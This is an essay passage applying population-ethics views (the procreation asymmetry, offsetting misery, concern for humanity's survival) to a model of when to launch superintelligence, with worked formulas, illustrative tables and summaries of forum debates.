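The view is weaker when people differ only in happiness. If Amy would have 40 happy years, Bobby would have 60, and neither would ever suffer, Pummer permits creating either. He suspects that people who find this wrong are not imagining a life without pain, boredom or frustration. He finds the permission harder to accept if both would also suffer for 6 months. To avoid this permission, he proposes that a person's happiness can "silence", or weaken, the reason that her own suffering gives against creating her. Bobby's 20 extra happy years then weaken the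 reason against creating him but not the reason against creating Amy, so we should create Bobby.

Silencing matters a lot for AI because longer lives contain more suffering. In one of Pummer's cases, a person who lives 20 years longer suffers for 3 months more. At that rate, someone who lived 1,400 years would suffer for about 17 of them. Without silencing, those years of suffering would be a reason to prefer creating people who die at 73.

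But silencing can also turn the permission to create happy people into a duty, as a case in one of Pummer's footnotes shows.

| Option | Fred, who exists anyway | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | breaks his toe | none |
| Red button | unhurt | Amy: 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering |
| Green button | breaks his toe | Bobby: 60 happy years, no suffering |

Amy's happiness silences the reason against creating her rather than nobody, so Fred's toe makes it wrong to do nothing. Pressing red is also wrong, because Bobby would be just as happy as Amy and suffer less. That leaves green, which differs from doing nothing only in that Bobby lives. Pummer finds this result plausible and describes a revision that avoids it. Anyone attracted to neutrality about creating happy people should prefer the revision.

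### Can good lives make up for bad ones?

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a choice between leaving Adam alone in the world and adding Eve, Cain and Abel without making him worse off. Eve and Cain would have good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad, at −1. If only complaints count, we should leave Adam alone, because Abel would have a complaint if he were added and nobody else would have one either way. Adam stands for the current generation, and any long future will include some people like Abel, so the same reasoning implies that we should prevent such a future.

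Thomas does not find this compelling. He uses Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Pummer's framework also comes from this distinction. The fact that Eve and Cain would have good lives cannot require us to create them, but it may justify creating Abel along with them.

Pummer agrees that good lives can sometimes justify bad ones, though he thinks a person's happiness can justify more suffering in their own life than in someone else's. He would permit creating billions of very happy people on a distant planet even if this also meant creating one barely miserable person. He suspects that enough very happy lives could justify even Zeke's 60 years of suffering, but that no number of marginally happy lives could. He doesn't say how much happiness is needed to justify a given amount of suffering, which a planner would need to know.

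Other versions allow no such offsetting. Knutsson (2024) holds that positive welfare can never counterbalance suffering, and doubts that positive welfare exists. On his view, the best possible population size is zero. He credits earlier writers with most of this view. Clark Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. Christoph Fehige compares a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a barrel filled to the rim. A single frustrated preference leaves the barrel slightly less than full, and nothing can make it fuller.

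These views avoid some famous difficulties. Arrhenius proved that no theory of population can satisfy several plausible conditions at once, but most of his proofs assume that gains to happy people can outweigh someone else's misery, which Knutsson rejects. But these views also imply that having almost any child is wrong as far as the child's own welfare goes. Knutsson accepts this and says that a conclusion's unpopularity is almost no argument against it. That is a fair point, but he also thinks most of the disagreement comes from differing judgements, and his certainty that no amount of joy could justify an hour of somebody else's pain is one of them.

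### Ella and the people who need not exist

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, challenges the complaint-based explanation with a proof. He considers theories on which an option is permissible if it harms nobody, where harming someone means leaving her worse off than she could have been or giving her a life that is bad overall. The proof involves Ella, who will exist whatever we do, and a very large group of others who need not exist.

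| Option | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Ella as she is | −9 | never exists |
| Modest lives for all | 1 | 1 |
| Wonderful lives for the others | −10 | 1,000 |

If modest lives were unavailable, we could leave Ella as she is, since −9 would be the best she could have. Once they are available, every option looks bad. If we leave Ella as she is, the world contains only misery when everyone could have had a good life. If we choose wonderful lives for the others, Ella, who already has a complaint at −9, gets −10. If we choose modest lives, each of the others falls 999 short of what they could have had, and there is no limit to how many of them there may be. The remaining possibility is that all three options are wrong. Campbell shows that, in a version with only one other person, the theories of Michael McDermott and Joe Horton both permit leaving Ella at −9.

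Modest lives for all seems the best answer, but Campbell objects that it gives people who exist anyway absolute priority over people who need not exist. In his test case, Josie could live alone with a welfare of 100, have 101 while many new people have 1, or share a world in which everybody has 99. Absolute priority would require the second option, even though it gives Josie only one unit more than living alone. A defender can reply that only misery deserves such priority, so Ella has it because she would otherwise have a bad life, but Josie does not because her life is excellent in every case. This reply still permits unlimited shortfalls for the others in Ella's case, so it does not refute the proof, but it makes the consequence easier to accept.

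### Launches with uncertain results

Thomas is mainly concerned with risk, which he says existing theories of the asymmetry barely addressed. He proposes three principles that turn any choice between two risky options into a choice without risk.

Suppose a fair coin decides how a launch goes. On heads, it goes well and a particular child lives. On tails, everyone dies and the child never exists. Under one principle, doubling the number of people in the same position makes no difference, so we can imagine two such children who both live on heads. Under a second, it doesn't matter in which state of the world a person gets her results, as long as the probabilities stay the same, so we can let the second child live on tails instead. Exactly one child then lives however the coin lands. Under a third, it doesn't matter which person gets which result within a state, so we can make it the same child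 both times. Together, the principles treat a 50% chance that one child lives as equivalent to a certainty that one of two does.

On Thomas's principles, a launch with a 50% chance of ending humanity is equivalent, as far as future people go, to a safe launch followed by half as many of them. On a theory that is neutral about how many people will exist, the smaller number is not a loss.

He illustrates the method with a wide, hard theory, which he thinks is probably the most popular type. The theory adds up the effect on people who exist under both options, the difference in welfare between equal numbers of contingent people, and any negative welfare among the extra people in the larger group. Under risk, it uses expected numbers and expected totals.

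Suppose that 10 billion people would be born after a successful launch, each with a well-being of 100. Launching now carries a 50% risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause cuts it to 17.4%, so the expected number of births is 5 billion with an immediate launch and 8.26 billion with a pause. The theory compares 5 billion people on each side, who are equally well off, and gives no weight to the other 3.26 billion, who would have good lives. If the pause would also raise everyone's well-being to 110, it gains 50 billion units of well-being. If everyone's well-being were instead −10, the extra people would count. Their expected misery of 32.6 billion units would be a reason to launch now, because an early launch is more likely to cause extinction and so prevent their lives. The theory therefore supports the earlier conclusion that a child who never lives because of extinction loses nothing.

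The theory also allows offsetting, because it adds up welfare before checking whether the extra people are badly off. The happiness of 99 people can therefore outweigh the misery of one. Someone who thinks misery cannot be outweighed would have to add up the bad lives separately.

Pummer handles risk less formally. If creating Amy would give her a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of a life containing only 6 months of suffering, the large chance of happiness justifies the small chance of misery. It would be a mistake to reason that we must not take the risk because creating a happy person is never required and creating a miserable one is wrong. He is less sure about extreme cases, such as giving up the chance to save 100 people for a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy ones, and he does not assume that a permitting reason grows stronger in proportion to the expected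 number of happy lives.

### How the asymmetry affects the launch date

Hurried AI development may create very large numbers of suffering beings, which is a reason to delay. These could be people living under cruel institutions, or the AI systems themselves if they can suffer. Bostrom's paper on timing sets the second possibility aside. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) examines it through Emma, an AI system whose makers harm her in the course of aligning her. Her alignment takes many millennia of cognitive processing, so the harm far exceeds any in a typical human life, and her makers may first have to create and destroy many unaligned versions of her. In a case like Emma's, a pause devoted to such safety research would add to the suffering it was meant to prevent, so the argument for delay depends on doing safety research without this kind of harm.

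Waiting also prolongs present conditions, in which some children are born into miserable lives that a good launch might have prevented, and this is a reason to hurry. Bostrom counts widespread suffering among humans and animals among the harms of forgoing superintelligence. He does not estimate the amount of suffering, which depends heavily on whether animals count.

Extinction prevents all later human misery, so it is less of a loss on a view that counts future misery but not future happiness than it is on presentism. Waiting makes survival more likely, and therefore later misery too, which on this view is another reason for speed.

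Carefully developed AI might cure painful diseases or end extreme poverty, relieving misery that would otherwise continue for centuries. This favours delay if developers and governments use the time to build systems and institutions that serve the worst off, but merely postponing the same launch would help nobody who would be miserable afterwards.

We can add these effects to the timing model as follows:

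V(t) = N × E(t) − w × M(t)

Here N is the number of people alive now, E(t) is their expected remaining years each, as before, and w is the number of good years it takes to outweigh one miserable year. M(t) is the expected number of miserable life-years among people and other beings not yet in existence:

M(t) = c × t + (1 − P) × S(t) + P × X

P is again the risk at launch, and c is the number of miserable life-years that begin during each year of waiting. S(t) is the misery that follows if humanity survives, whether AI causes it or fails to prevent it. X is the misery that follows a launch that kills everyone. No term counts the happy lives of people not yet born.

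### The same wait with and without results

This example uses the basic death rates of the timing model. The extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. All the figures for misery are invented.

- Five million children a year are born into lives with 40 years of misery each, so c is 0.2 billion.
- After an immediate launch that humanity survives, 20 billion beings are miserable for 100 years each, so S starts at 2,000 billion.
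- Extinction leaves no misery behind, so X is zero.
- One miserable year outweighs one good year, so w is 1.

The table compares the totals, in billions of years, for an immediate launch and a ten-year wait. If the wait works, S falls by 10% a year along with the extinction risk; otherwise, only the extinction risk falls.

| | Good years for people alive now | Expected miserable years | Balance |
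|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 8,960 | 1,600 | 7,360 |
| Ten-year wait that reduces misery | 8,185 | 651 | 7,534 |
| Ten-year wait that does not | 8,185 | 1,863 | 6,322 |

If we ignore misery, launching now is better than waiting by 775 billion years, or about 97 years for each person alive. If the wait works, counting misery makes waiting better, and the best wait grows from eight months to a little over five years. If the wait fails, counting misery strengthens the case for launching now, because waiting mainly makes humanity more likely to survive into a miserable future.

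A planner needs to be about 86% confident that a ten-year wait will work before choosing it over an immediate launch. If one miserable year outweighs five good ones, 34% confidence is enough, and if only misery matters, 22% is enough. The threshold never falls to zero, so even someone who cares only about preventing misery should not support a pause without some reason to think it will improve what comes after.

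The misery that begins during the wait is only 2 billion years in this example, too little to change the verdict. Counting animals could change it. Suppose 10 billion farmed animals were miserable at any one time, a launch would free them, and their years counted equally with ours. The wait would then add 100 billion miserable years, but it would still be the better choice if it worked. With 18 billion animals, launching now would again be better.

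The result also depends on the death rate. At the more realistic rate of 1% a year, people alive now already gain about 68 years each from the ten-year wait, so reducing misery only strengthens the case for waiting. If the wait does not reduce misery, launching now can still be better, provided one miserable year outweighs more than about two good ones.

### Does the asymmetry welcome extinction?

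Critics argue that counting future misery but ignoring future happiness implies that we should welcome the end of humanity. Suppose that nobody ever launches superintelligence and that five million miserable lives continue to begin each year. People alive now have about 320 billion years of life left between them. In the model, new misery would cancel all of it after 1,600 years, and if humanity lasted longer than that, everyone's painless death today would be the better outcome. By the same measure, it would also be better than an immediate launch if one miserable year outweighed more than 5.6 good ones.

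Pummer's first defence is that his view allows for moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that the happiness of possible people is a source of it. A launch that killed everyone would give eight billion people the strongest possible complaint. His view is also about which acts are wrong and does not rank outcomes, so it never implies that an empty world is better. This is enough to condemn a reckless launch if we judge acts by the complaints of separate people and do not let a great many future complaints add up without limit, but not if we add up years as the model does.

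The other defence is that good enough lives can offset miserable ones. In the example, 125 million of the 130 million children born each year are not miserable, so there are 25 tolerable or happy lives for each miserable one. If those lives can justify the miserable ones, we may let humanity continue. But we would have no duty towards future people to do so, and a generation that chose to have no children would not wrong them. The asymmetry therefore cannot support the duty wanted by people who think extinction would be a tragedy even if a generation chose it.

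Knutsson (2015) gives a different reply, which he credits to Meacham. The critics' thought experiments compare a world in which humanity survives with one in which it dies out, and these worlds differ in much besides the number of happy lives. The asymmetry concerns only the addition of lives, other things being equal. This is a good reason to distrust our reaction to a launch that kills everyone, because most of our horror is about the killing. The reply is less effective against Glover's infertility pill, which kills nobody but leaves many people feeling that something has gone wrong.

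In a later essay, Knutsson accepts the ranking that critics find absurd, in which an empty world is best. The essay quotes the philosopher Hermann Vetter, who wrote in 1971 that "if mankind ceases to exist, all suffering is extinguished perfectly". This ranking does not by itself imply that anyone may bring about an empty world, and Knutsson lists spending on preventing extinction among the practical questions that remain. Even so, a planner who held this view and simply minimised misery would have a reason to prefer a launch likely to kill everyone.

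That reason depends on X being zero. An AI that killed everyone might go on to create beings that suffer, and nobody knows how many. If a failed launch left as much misery behind as a successful one, extinction would prevent no misery, and the higher extinction risk of an early launch would no longer count in its favor.

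## Adding some concern for humanity's survival

Few people hold a person-affecting view so strict that they would see the end of humanity as bad only because eight billion people would die early. Someone can feel no duty to create happy people and still be dismayed by the thought of a last generation. The timing model can include this concern by adding a number k, the life-years per living person that humanity's survival is worth beyond what the living gain for themselves. If k is 40, the end of humanity, apart from the deaths involved, is as bad as every living person losing the 40 years she could expect without AI. In Parfit's case, everyone can live for a thousand years but nobody can have children. Anyone who would turn this down for the sake of later generations has a k of at least 960 or so.

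People with different moral views can accept this term. A presentist may count what living people want as well as how long they live, and many living people want humanity to go on. Someone with a hybrid view gives future lives some weight, but less than present ones. Someone unsure which theory is right may give some credence to impersonal views.

### What living people want

A commenter on Bostrom's forum post objects that existing people care about the future of humanity, not just about how long and how well they live. The commenter is confident that almost any elected politician would call an outcome like that of Glover's infertility pill a catastrophe.

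Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes but doubts that they count for much in practice. Governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and they often leave debts to later generations. The critic answers that plans for nuclear waste run for hundreds of years, and that governments neglect the distant future mainly because they cannot predict it. Extinction is an exception, since a country will certainly not exist in a century if everyone in it dies.

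Another commenter points to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a couple who have one child instead of three still care whether there are any children at all, and people who spend nothing on preventing extinction may not expect it. It does suggest that most people's k is modest, or that they have never thought about humanity's survival.

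Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Much of what we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, depends on human activity and would vanish with us. This gives us a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't depend on benefits to future people. But if a launch killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to be disappointed, so a presentist can count the loss only by accepting that it can be bad for someone if her wishes fail after her death. A presentist who thinks welfare consists entirely of experiences has to leave this loss out.

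### Dying out and being gone

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, such as Narveson's, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views add that it is bad for humanity to be gone. Parfit, for instance, thought that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. If people have 40 years left on average, his view implies that k is much greater than 39.

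The two kinds of view differ most clearly when nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, so that humanity fades out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists see nothing wrong with this, but the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In the basic timing model, launching this superintelligence would count as a complete success if everyone alive got their 1,400 years.

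Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, but still favours strong efforts to prevent a catastrophe. One reason is that dying in a catastrophe that ends humanity may be worse than dying in another disaster. People usually comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. If they knew that it was, and that their friends and children would die too, they might feel a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause.

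This extra suffering has the same effect in the model as a further loss, because adding k years when humanity survives changes the comparison between launch dates as much as subtracting k years when it dies out. An equivalence theorist who thinks that the terror of such a death is as bad as losing 40 years of life therefore gets the same answers as someone with a k of 40. But a catastrophe lasting a week could hardly be as bad for each victim as losing a thousand years of life, and an instant one would cause no terror. Further-loss views put no such limit on k. The loss of future happiness depends on how many people would have lived, but some of the other losses these views add, such as an unfinished scientific theory of the universe or the disappearance of the only moral agents we know of, do not.

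### What k does to the launch date

In the choice between launching now and never launching, survival adds k to both sides. Launching gives (1 − x)(1,400 + k) and never launching gives 40 + k, so the highest acceptable risk is

x = 1 − (40 + k)/(1,400 + k)

When launch can wait, the quantity to maximise is E(t) + k(1 − P), where E(t) is the expected remaining life of people alive today and P is the risk at launch. Another year of waiting now has an extra benefit, because it makes humanity's survival more likely. The best date comes when

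P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r(1 + k × m₁ × e^(m₀t)))

If k is zero, this is the earlier formula. The last factor grows with time because fewer of the people alive today are left to lose from further delay, while survival is worth as much as before. The table assumes the original death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year. Its last two columns start from a risk of 50%.

| k | Now-or-never limit | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch | Expected years for people alive now |
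|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 |
| 40 | 94% | 11 months | 9.6 years | 18.1% | 910 |
| 100 | 91% | 1.2 years | 10 years | 17.3% | 909 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 5.5 years | 15 years | 10.1% | 874 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 24 years | 35 years | 1.3% | 600 |

Setting k to 40 changes almost nothing, although it doubles the badness of extinction for people with ordinary lifespans. The prospect of 1,400 years of life is so large that concern for humanity has to be worth hundreds of years per person before it makes much difference. At k = 1,000, the living lose only about 4% of their expected years, and the risk at launch falls by nearly half. At k = 10,000, they lose a third. With the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, and starting from a 50% risk, the wait is 17 years without k, and 18, 23 and 40 years for k = 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

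The now-or-never limits assume that humanity's future is worth as much without superintelligence as with it, which is doubtful. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 years per living person if nobody ever launches, but 20,000 after a good launch because people then live longer and settle other worlds. The limit is then 95%, not 57%. If a good launch made the future more than 35 times as valuable, concern for the future would raise the limit above the presentist's 97%. People who care about the long run therefore often oppose a permanent ban. The waiting times depend less on this assumption, because a launch eventually happens under every option, so only the value of the future after a launch matters.

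A very large k does not mean waiting forever either, because other catastrophes could end humanity during the wait. If only survival counts, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the best launch date where the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals h, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This gives P = h/(h + r), the same formula as the limit for people who expect endless lives, with h in place of their own death rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is about 38 years if h is 0.1% and about 17 years if h is 1%.

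The essay also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors will accept riskier gambles than humanity should. For example, a developer who cares only about their own lifespan, and who must either launch now or never launch, would hold back at a risk of 98% but would launch if a technique cut the risk to 90%.

### How much risk for a year's delay

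People who argue about this online sometimes state how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to avoid one more year of delay. We can translate these figures into values of k. At the current death rate, each living person loses about 0.78% of the 1,400 years, or 10.9 years, from a year's delay and gains one ordinary year, so the net loss is 9.9 years. When the risk is already small, waiting is worthwhile if the yearly fall in risk, multiplied by 1,400 + k, is more than 9.9.

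| Risk accepted to avoid a year's delay | Whose figure | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | a presentist who counts only lifespans | 0 |
| 0.1% | a 2025 comment on the LessWrong forum, all things considered | 8,500 |
| 0.01% | another participant's guess at what societies would endorse | 97,000 |
| 0.002% | the first commenter, if deaths were the only cost of delay | 490,000 |

The commenter's two figures differ by a factor of 50 for an empirical reason, not an ethical one. The higher figure allows for a chance of perhaps 1% a year that some shock, such as a war or a pandemic, leaves the world developing powerful AI under worse government. If so, a year's delay is itself risky, and the commenter's real concern for the future is closer to the last row than to the second.

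The participant who guessed 0.01% would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier. The reply was that governments already seem to run large nuclear risks that they could reduce by giving something up. People may also judge the same trade differently depending on whether it means speeding up or choosing not to slow down.

An advocate of faster AI development put the common-sense rate nearer 1%, citing how much more societies spend on health care than on preventing extinction. The first commenter answered that people care much more about their children growing up than about old people dying, and that health spending does not show how they would trade one against the other. The commenter guessed that common sense would favor delaying AI indefinitely, even if delay made nothing safer, once AI was likely to kill between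 5% and 20% of people. In the now-or-never formula, those limits imply a k between 5,400 and 25,800. People's caution about their own lives could explain part of that k, since the formula assumes no risk aversion.

The value of k matters most when the risk is low. The first commenter thinks a well-timed pause of five years could halve the risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the pause would cut it by one percentage point a year, enough for everyone in the table to wait, including the presentist. If it starts at 2%, the cut would be 0.2 points a year, and everyone except the presentist would wait. The advocate of speed, however, thinks even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk only slightly.

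In another exchange, the same advocate supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during the pause, so k would have to be about 9,000 for it to be worthwhile. The advocate's opponent conceded that if future lives have no value, pausing is bad when it reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a notably larger reduction.

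A further objection is that accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year would be disastrous, because the chance of extinction would reach 63% after a century. But once a launch succeeds, people have the long lives they took the risk for and don't need to take it again. The objection would apply to a society that took a new 1% risk every year without ever getting the benefit.

### Whether a small weight can stay small

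The advocate of speed has a more general argument against caring about future people in this way. There may be more than 10²³ of them, so if each has any significant moral weight, the eight billion people alive now count for almost nothing by comparison. The advocate rejects any theory with this result, whatever the risk from AI.

The arithmetic supports the worry. If 10²³ future people would each live 70 years, that is about 875 trillion years of future life for each person alive today. A hybrid view that gave each of those years one trillionth of the weight of a year of a living person's life would have a k of 875, and the living would wait around 15 years for a launch. At one hundred-billionth, k would be 8,750, and they would wait more than 30 years. Nobody's intuitions are fine enough to choose between those two weights, and any weight that most people would recognise as "some concern"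 is far larger than either.

Some people accept this. Torres quotes an essay by Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, which holds that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, far worse than the billions of painful deaths. Even then, people alive now would count for something in the timing model. If other catastrophes pose a risk of 0.1% a year, they could expect about 565 more years under the 38-year wait. But around 30% of them would die before the launch at the realistic death rate, and 60% at the original one, so the advocate is right that the harm to them is enormous.

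A better reply is that concern for survival need not grow with the number of people. Someone who wants humanity to go on because she loves music and hopes that somebody will finish science does not want it a thousand times more when she learns that the galaxy has room for a thousand times as many people. Her k depends on how much she would give up, as in Parfit's case, and it can stay at 100 or 1,000. The same is true of a hybrid view that caps the total value of future lives, though its defenders then have to justify where they set the cap.

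A similar problem arises under moral uncertainty. Suppose someone gives impersonal views a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being true and adds up value across theories, weighting each by its probability. Even with the smaller future in Thornley's charity example, 10¹⁷ lives of 70 years, her k would be about 87,500. A tiny doubt about person-affecting views would then decide the matter, because impersonal views put far more value at stake.

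Bostrom, who sees the person-affecting stance as at most one part of the truth, suggests that it could be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". Each theory would get seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, with no extra seats for claiming higher stakes, and the delegates would bargain. With a starting risk of 50%, a caucus for the living would want to launch after 9.4 years, but it could agree to wait 15 years, which would lose the living 4% of their expected years. That delay would give the caucus for survival a much lower risk, while a wait of 35 years would lose the living far more. A deal nearer 15 years than 35 seems likely, although the result would depend on the bargaining rules and on what happened if the talks failed.

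The critic of the forum post complains that the choice of moral framework largely determines the answer and that Bostrom's paper should have made this central. The complaint is fair for the now-or-never choice, where the limit falls from 97% to 12% as k rises from zero to 10,000. It is less fair for the launch date, since a k of 100 adds less than a year. Bostrom warns at the top of the forum version that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must consider other important factors.

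### If AI systems carry on without us

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but a misaligned superintelligence might build one of its own. The advocate of speed argues that the usual case for delay overlooks this possibility. If the AI systems that replaced us were conscious and had good lives, most of the future's value would survive our extinction. On this argument, anyone who still regards our replacement as an overwhelming loss to the future is favouring the human species for its own sake.

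For a hybrid view, or for someone who gives impersonal views some credence, this could greatly reduce k, because k would measure only how much better a human future is than one run by AI. Nobody knows what that difference is. The systems might not be conscious, or might want things that we would find worthless. The advocate replies that they might equally have better lives than ours, and that we should suspend judgement. But if the two possibilities are balanced, on average they give no reason for speed either, and the deaths of people alive now still count in full.

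Torres notes that the word "extinction" can hide this disagreement. Some writers define humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, or include any descendants with a comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On such definitions, a superintelligence that killed every human being might count as a surviving member of humanity. Two people who agree that we must avoid human extinction may therefore want quite different futures.

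The advocate's opponents answer that their concern was never impartial in this sense. They expect to share far more values with the next generation of humans than with AI systems, and one of them adds that each generation inherits obligations to the next. The advocate tests this with a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans replaces them. The advocate suspects most people would choose the first.

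If so, they value having human rather than alien successors at less than about 100 years per living person, and the launch date hardly changes. But the case compares human successors with other conscious ones, so it cannot show how much people would give up to prevent a future with nobody in it. Since nobody knows whether a failed launch would leave conscious beings behind, a planner guided by living people's preferences would have to ask them about both outcomes.
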